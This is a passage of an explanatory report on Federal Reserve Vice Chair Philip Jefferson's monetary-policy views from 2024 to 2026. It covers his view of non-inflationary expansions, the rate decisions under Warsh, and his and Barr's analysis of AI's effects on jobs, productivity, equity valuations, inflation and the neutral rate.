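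He also warned that an overheated labor market could eventually harm low-paid workers. Companies that can't find staff may buy technology that replaces these workers. Some young people may take unstable jobs instead of training, and lose those jobs in the next recession.

The lecture implies that the FOMC should let an expansion run for as long as inflation stays under control. Jefferson did not specify a maximum length or an unemployment rate at which the committee should step in. In December 2019 the median FOMC participant expected unemployment to stay below 4 percent through 2022, with inflation rising only to the 2 percent goal. By Jefferson's reasoning, the committee did not need to cool such an economy, however low unemployment was, but it did need to cool the economy in 2022, when inflation was high.

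The main objection to running the economy hot is that the resulting inflation hurts poorer people. Toomey raised it at the 2022 hearing, calling high inflation a tax that falls especially on low-income workers. Jefferson agrees, which is why he recommends only non-inflationary expansions. The lecture did not address what the Fed should do if slightly higher inflation would bring many more low-skilled people into work, as in Alves and Violante's model. Jefferson's commitment to 2 percent inflation suggests that he would reject that trade-off.

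Two months later in Philadelphia, Jefferson described a further limit in *Economic Mobility and the Dual Mandate* (2025). He noted that children of the richest American parents end up, on average, 30 percentile points higher in the income distribution than children of the poorest. He argued that long expansions help people move up and that stable prices make it easier for families to plan for college. But mobility is not part of the Fed's mandate, and he called interest rates "blunt instruments" for improving it because they affect the whole economy and cannot target one group. In his view, then, narrower gaps are a welcome result of meeting the dual mandate, but the Fed should not set rates to produce them. He also conjectured that greater mobility might make monetary policy more effective.

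### Rate cuts, a new chair and a return to inflation

The FOMC cut its interest rate target by one percentage point in late 2024. Taking questions after the Swarthmore lecture, Jefferson said policy was still restrictive, meaning rates were high enough to push inflation down. When students asked about the Trump administration's tariffs and limits on immigration, he said the Fed could "be patient" and wait to see their net effect, The Swarthmore Phoenix reported. He would not speculate about who might succeed Powell.

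By January 2026 the committee had lowered the target range by another three-quarters of a point, to between 3.50 and 3.75 percent, and then paused. At the Brookings Institution on February 6, Jefferson supported the pause. Reuters (2026) quoted him as calling policy "well positioned" for risks to both employment and prices. Inflation was about a point above target and little closer to it than a year earlier, but he expected it to start falling again and unemployment to stay near 4.4 percent.

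News reports in August 2025 listed Jefferson among the administration's eleven candidates to succeed Powell, but he was not one of the five finalists that October. Kevin Warsh, a former governor, became chair in May 2026. The change did not affect Jefferson's post or either of his terms, but he now serves under a chair with whom he had differed in public. Before taking office, Warsh had argued that artificial intelligence would raise productivity enough to lower inflation and allow rate cuts, while Jefferson had warned at Brookings that spending on it could raise inflation first.

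The cuts had not come by October, when the target range was 3.75 to 4.00 percent, a quarter of a point higher than in January. Jefferson's February forecast had been right about jobs, as unemployment had fallen slightly to 4.1 percent, but wrong about inflation, which was 3.6 percent in the year to September.

His speeches that autumn put increasing weight on inflation. On October 1 he spoke at the business school of the University of Virginia, where he had earned his doctorate, as *Fed Vice Chair Jefferson to Speak on U.S. Economy and Monetary Policy* (2026) had announced. He said that inflation risks were still tilted upward and that further rate moves should depend on new data and financial conditions, according to ActionForex's *Fed's Jefferson Says Inflation Risks Tilt Upward, Future Policy Requires More Data* (2026). On November 13, in San Diego, he called the path of inflation "the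 more important signal" for rate decisions, as EconoTimes' *Fed's Jefferson Says Inflation Path Will Carry More Weight in Policy* (2026) reported.

This follows from the Swarthmore lecture. In December 2024 the median FOMC participant had put the sustainable unemployment rate at 4.2 percent, so the labor market of late 2026 was about as strong as the committee thought sustainable. With inflation well above target, the expansion no longer met Jefferson's condition of stable prices.

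Even so, Jefferson was less quick to raise rates than some of his colleagues. At the meeting of October 27 and 28, he voted with the majority as the FOMC decided 10 to 2 to leave rates unchanged. Lisa Cook and Beth Hammack, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, wanted a quarter-point increase. Jefferson had also not dissented at any meeting from his arrival in 2022 to the end of 2025, although three other governors had. Kennedy had warned both Cook and Jefferson against groupthink when they were nominees, but only Cook dissented that October. Votes are a poor guide to a member's independence, however, because much of the argument takes place before anyone votes.

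On November 19, at a conference in Brazil, Jefferson repeated that investment in artificial intelligence was adding to demand and inflation, according to EconoTimes' *Jefferson Says AI Investment Is Adding to U.S. Inflation Pressure* (2026). He had still not committed to the timing or size of a rate change. Investors expected the FOMC to raise its target by a quarter of a point at its next meeting, on December 8 and 9.

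## What he has said about artificial intelligence and the economy

Jefferson expects artificial intelligence (AI) to eventually make the American economy considerably more productive, but he thinks the spending needed to build it is raising inflation first. He reached this view over about a year of speeches. He gave *AI and the Economy* (2025) to young people at Germany's central bank in Frankfurt on November 7, 2025, and *AI, the Economy, and Financial Stability* (2025) at a conference in Cleveland two weeks later. In February 2026, he discussed productivity at the Brookings Institution in *Economic Outlook and Supply-Side (Dis)Inflation Dynamics* (2026). He gave *New Technology, Old Questions: Productivity Puzzles and the Macroeconomy* (2026) at the University of California, San Diego, on November 13, 2026, and returned to the subject in Brazil six days later.

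### Which workers AI helps and which it replaces

Jefferson began in Frankfurt by describing how quickly people had taken up AI. According to a study he cited, the share of American workers using generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, at work rose from 30.1 percent in December 2024 to 45.9 percent by the middle of 2025. Younger, better-educated and higher-paid workers used it most. He also cited research by Erik Brynjolfsson and coauthors on customer-support agents, who resolved 14 percent more issues per hour with AI tools. Novices and low-skilled agents improved much more.

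These findings have opposite implications for the gap between more- and less-educated workers, which Jefferson had studied as a professor. AI seems to help less-skilled workers most, but they are less likely to use it. The research on support agents also dates from 2023 and concerned AI that assisted people. *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy* (Courtenay Brown, 2026) reports that by late 2026 start-ups were letting AI develop products and fix bugs independently. The benefit workers get from an AI assistant is a poor guide to which of them will keep their jobs when AI does the whole task.

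Jefferson called the disruption of jobs "a real risk" and thought job losses were likely in certain firms and occupations. He mentioned large employers that had lowered their hiring plans, and research suggesting that young, inexperienced workers were faring worse than others. But he recalled that the personal computer had put some people out of work and had also led to new industries. He declined to forecast the net effect on employment, which he considered "highly uncertain".

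He was more definite about what job losses would mean for the whole economy, and suggested treating them as a source of slack, meaning capacity that the economy is not using. If a company replaces ten of its 100 employees with software and produces as much as before, the economy's output is below what it could be until those ten find work. That slack tends to hold down wages and prices. If the ten move straight into more productive jobs, output rises and no slack appears.

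Michael Barr, a fellow governor, reviewed the evidence on jobs in *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (February 2026). He found no substantial effect on total employment so far. In payroll data, however, employment of early-career workers in exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen relative to both experienced workers in the same occupations and young workers in less exposed ones. In a New York Fed survey, many more firms using AI planned to retrain staff than to lay them off.

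National unemployment was 4.1 percent in September 2026, so AI had clearly not caused mass joblessness by then. But the rate could stay low even if AI were hurting entry-level workers in a few occupations, because they are too small a group to move it much. Jefferson's view of AI's effect on jobs hardly changed over the year. In Brazil he said that displacement would be a serious challenge for the households affected, and that AI might also create jobs and businesses nobody has yet imagined, according to Sina Finance's *美联储副主席杰斐逊称人工智能加剧短期通胀* (2026).

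### When productivity rises

Productivity, or output per hour worked, had picked up before AI could have done much to raise it. Jefferson said at Brookings that business-sector productivity had grown 2.2 percent a year from the start of 2020 to the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.5 percent over the previous business cycle. Over that period, the faster growth raised output per hour by about 4 percent more than the earlier rate would have. He attributed part of the improvement, possibly a one-time gain, to labor-saving technology that firms bought during the pandemic's staff shortages, and part to a wave of new companies, many of them in high-tech industries. He thought AI might already have had some early effect, but most economists expected the bulk of its gains to come later.

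In San Diego he said AI could raise the economy's productive capacity "substantially but gradually", and that the size and timing of the gains were uncertain, EconoTimes reported. Barr had given reasons to expect a delay. Factories benefited fully from electricity only after their owners redesigned them around it, which took decades, and manufacturers that adopt a new technology often become less productive before they become more productive.

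Barr cited a study estimating that AI would add 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year over the next decade to total factor productivity growth, the part of output growth that extra labor and equipment cannot explain. The top of that range would be comparable to the contribution of internet technologies in the late 1990s. Barr added that overall growth might not rise by the full amount, because the benefits of earlier inventions may be fading.

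The economist Chad Syverson (2026) wrote in August that nobody could yet be certain whether AI was affecting productivity across the economy, or by how much. Executives have reported larger gains than researchers can find in measures such as company revenue, according to Fortune (2026). San Francisco Fed researchers compared the situation with the mid-1990s and suggested that a boom might have begun but would become clear only in retrospect. They may be right, but the comparison is hard to test because one would expect weak data both at the start of a boom and if no boom were coming.

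Some of the reported gains are very large. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, told a Fed conference in November 2026 that AI had made its engineers five times as productive and cut the cost of developing new features by 80 percent. These two figures are the same claim, because an engineer who does five times as much work costs a fifth as much per feature. Building features is only part of what a lender does, so the whole company's productivity may have risen much less.

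### AI stocks and the dot-com boom

In Cleveland, Jefferson discussed whether AI stocks were repeating the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, when enthusiasm for the internet drove up share prices, which later collapsed. Dot-com stocks rose by more than 200 percent between 1996 and 1999, only a little faster than AI-related stocks had risen since 2022.

He nevertheless thought a repeat was less likely, for three reasons. The leading AI companies mostly have established and growing profits, while many dot-com firms had little or none. AI share prices were also much lower relative to profits than dot-com prices at their peak. Finally, investors speculated less selectively in the 1990s. They could choose among more than 1,000 listed dot-com firms, whereas Jefferson counted about 50 listed companies focused on AI, and adding "dot-com" to a company's name was enough to raise its share price.

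That count is the weakest part of the comparison because it covers only the selection of AI companies held by an exchange-traded fund, whereas the dot-com figure counts listed firms. Jefferson also acknowledged that the growth of private markets might hide some of the enthusiasm. Anthropic, a leading AI developer, was still private when he spoke. It priced its shares for a stock market listing on November 18, 2026, as EconoTimes noted.

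His point about profits is stronger, and Barr made it too. But Barr also noticed that some companies had begun to spread the cost of AI chips over five years or more in their accounts, instead of the usual three. A company that spreads the cost of $30 billion of chips over five years records $6 billion a year instead of $10 billion, so its reported profit is $4 billion higher in each of the first three years. If the chips wear out or become obsolete after three years, the company will have overstated the profits that reassure investors.

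Debt matters more for the rest of the economy than a fall in share prices. When a company with no debt loses most of its market value, its shareholders bear the loss, but when a heavily indebted company fails, its lenders lose money and may cut back on other loans. Jefferson said that AI firms had for the most part borrowed little, but that several large bond issues in the preceding weeks might mark a change. He added that losses could grow if borrowing did. Barr later cited an estimate that AI investment would require $1 trillion of new debt over five years. He recalled that companies had laid too much fiber-optic cable around 2000, which had put bond markets under stress.

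In a Fed survey that autumn, 30 percent of market contacts named a turn in sentiment about AI as a salient risk, up from 9 percent in the spring. Jefferson declined to judge how likely such a turn was.

### Inflation now and later

In 2025 Jefferson thought AI could push prices down or up. It could push them down by raising productivity, which lowers the cost of producing each unit. If hourly pay rises by 4 percent a year, for example, labor costs per unit rise by about 2.5 percent when productivity grows by 1.5 percent, but by only about 1.8 percent when it grows by 2.2 percent, which gives firms less reason to raise prices. AI could push prices up, he said, because pay was rising for people with AI skills and data centers compete with other users for land and energy. He did not predict which effect would be stronger, and said it was probably "still too soon to tell" what AI meant for monetary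 policy.

In Frankfurt and Cleveland, he described upward pressure only on particular prices. At Brookings, he argued that excitement about AI was already driving a boom in data-center construction, and that this extra demand could temporarily raise overall inflation unless monetary policy offset it. He hoped that strong productivity growth would later help bring inflation down.

By November 2026 he no longer treated this as only a possibility. *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'* (Schneider, 2026) quotes him as saying in Brazil, "Currently, the AI buildout is exerting upward pressure on demand and inflation." He said higher productivity would relieve that pressure later, but gave no date. According to Sina Finance, he considered shocks that affect demand and supply at different times especially hard for policymakers.

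Jefferson changed his view after inflation rose further above target. His remarks in 2025 were reasonable given the data he had then, when he mainly blamed tariffs for the lack of progress on inflation.

Several of Jefferson's colleagues had reached similar conclusions. Chicago Fed president Austan Goolsbee said AI investment was contributing to "disturbingly high" inflation (CBS News, 2026, *AI is fueling "disturbingly high" inflation, Chicago Fed president says*). San Francisco Fed president Mary Daly warned that AI demand could spread beyond high-end chips before supply caught up (Brown and Irwin, 2026, *SF Fed president*). In that case, the pressure on prices would last longer than the Fed would normally be willing to ignore. Governor Lisa Cook was more specific than Jefferson about the relief. She expected productivity gains to lower inflation modestly within the next few years (Irwin,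 2026, *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*).

### Whether AI justifies lower interest rates

Warsh's case for rate cuts depends on AI lowering inflation, a view Schmedders (2026) discussed in *Why the Fed is not ready to bet on AI just yet*. The view has a respectable precedent. New York Fed president John Williams said in *Productivity growth and the challenge of real-time policymaking* that the productivity boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s contributed to prosperity and low inflation.

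If productivity growth has risen, output and pay can both grow faster without pushing up prices. A central bank that relied on an old estimate of how fast the economy can grow would mistake healthy growth for overheating, keep rates too high and leave fewer people in work. Waiting for proof is also harmful, because such shifts are extremely difficult to identify while they are happening, as Williams said in Reuters' *Fed's Williams* (2026).

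Jefferson accepted part of this reasoning in Frankfurt. He said that if AI makes the economy's capacity grow faster, the Fed may not need to react as strongly to what would once have looked like a tight labor market. That is a reason to hold off on raising rates, but it is not enough to justify the cuts Warsh has argued for.

Barr argued that a lasting productivity boom would actually call for higher rates, because it would raise the neutral rate, the level at which monetary policy neither stimulates nor restrains the economy. Companies would want to borrow more to invest, and households expecting higher incomes would save less. If the neutral rate rises by half a point and the Fed leaves its own rate alone, policy has become half a point looser without a vote. In the simplest textbook model of growth, the neutral rate after inflation is

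r* = ρ + θg

where ρ is households' impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person and θ is the strength of their wish to keep consumption steady over time. With θ equal to 1, a lasting rise in growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent, the same as the rise in productivity growth that Jefferson cited, would raise the neutral rate by 0.7 percentage points. The model leaves out much that matters in practice. In August 2026, for instance, weak housing investment was offsetting the upward pressure from data centers on interest rates, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026).

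Barr had already raised his estimate of the neutral rate modestly in 2025, and he concluded that the AI boom was "unlikely to be a reason for lowering policy rates". At Brookings, Jefferson agreed that persistently faster productivity growth would probably raise the neutral rate, at least temporarily, but he did not draw Barr's conclusion about rate cuts. The late 1990s fit Barr's argument, since the federal funds rate stayed near or above 5 percent for most of that period even though inflation was low.

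The effect on inflation depends largely on whether productivity rises before people expect it to. Williams said that people adjust their expectations slowly after productivity growth rises, so at first the economy behaves as if the gain were temporary. Supply would then grow before households and companies started spending in anticipation, and inflation could fall for a while without higher rates. That sequence would support Warsh's argument. With AI, the expectations seem to have come first, since companies are building data centers for gains that the national data do not yet clearly show. On this point, Jefferson and Barr have the stronger argument for now.

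Jefferson and Barr differ somewhat over people who lose their jobs to AI. Jefferson described them as slack, which suggests that lower interest rates could help them back into work without much inflation. Barr considered the worse possibility that AI permanently reduces demand for many kinds of jobs. Unemployment would then stay higher even in a healthy economy, and rate cuts could not fix it. Barr expected the disruption to be relatively short, but warned that policymakers might struggle to tell the two situations apart.

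Three kinds of data would help to decide between these positions.

| What to watch | Would support lower rates | Would support higher rates |
|---|---|---|
| Labor cost per unit of output | Slows while unemployment stays near 4 percent | Keeps growing well above 2 percent a year |
| Prices beyond chips, energy and construction | Rise by about 2 percent a year or less | Speed up as AI spending spreads |
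| People who lose jobs to AI | Stay out of work while vacancies and pay growth fall | Stay out of work while vacancies and pay growth hold up |

High inflation and low unemployment are poor conditions for cutting rates. They are less useful for judging AI's effect, because tariffs and energy costs were also putting pressure on prices in 2026. *Fed officials flag AI boom as inflation driver before October vote* (Almazora, 2026) reports that by October Warsh, too, was weighing the price pressure from AI.

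On November 16, Warsh gave the *Opening remarks by Chairman Warsh* (2026) at a San Francisco conference held by his task force on productivity and jobs. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, one of the task force's leaders, argued that regulation and limited competition block rapid change in health care, education and housing, so AI may destroy fewer jobs than people fear but also raise productivity less than they hope. Erik Wexler, who runs the health system Providence, countered that using AI to transcribe appointments saves some of its physicians two to four hours of paperwork a day. This will raise measured productivity only if those physicians treat more patients or work fewer hours.
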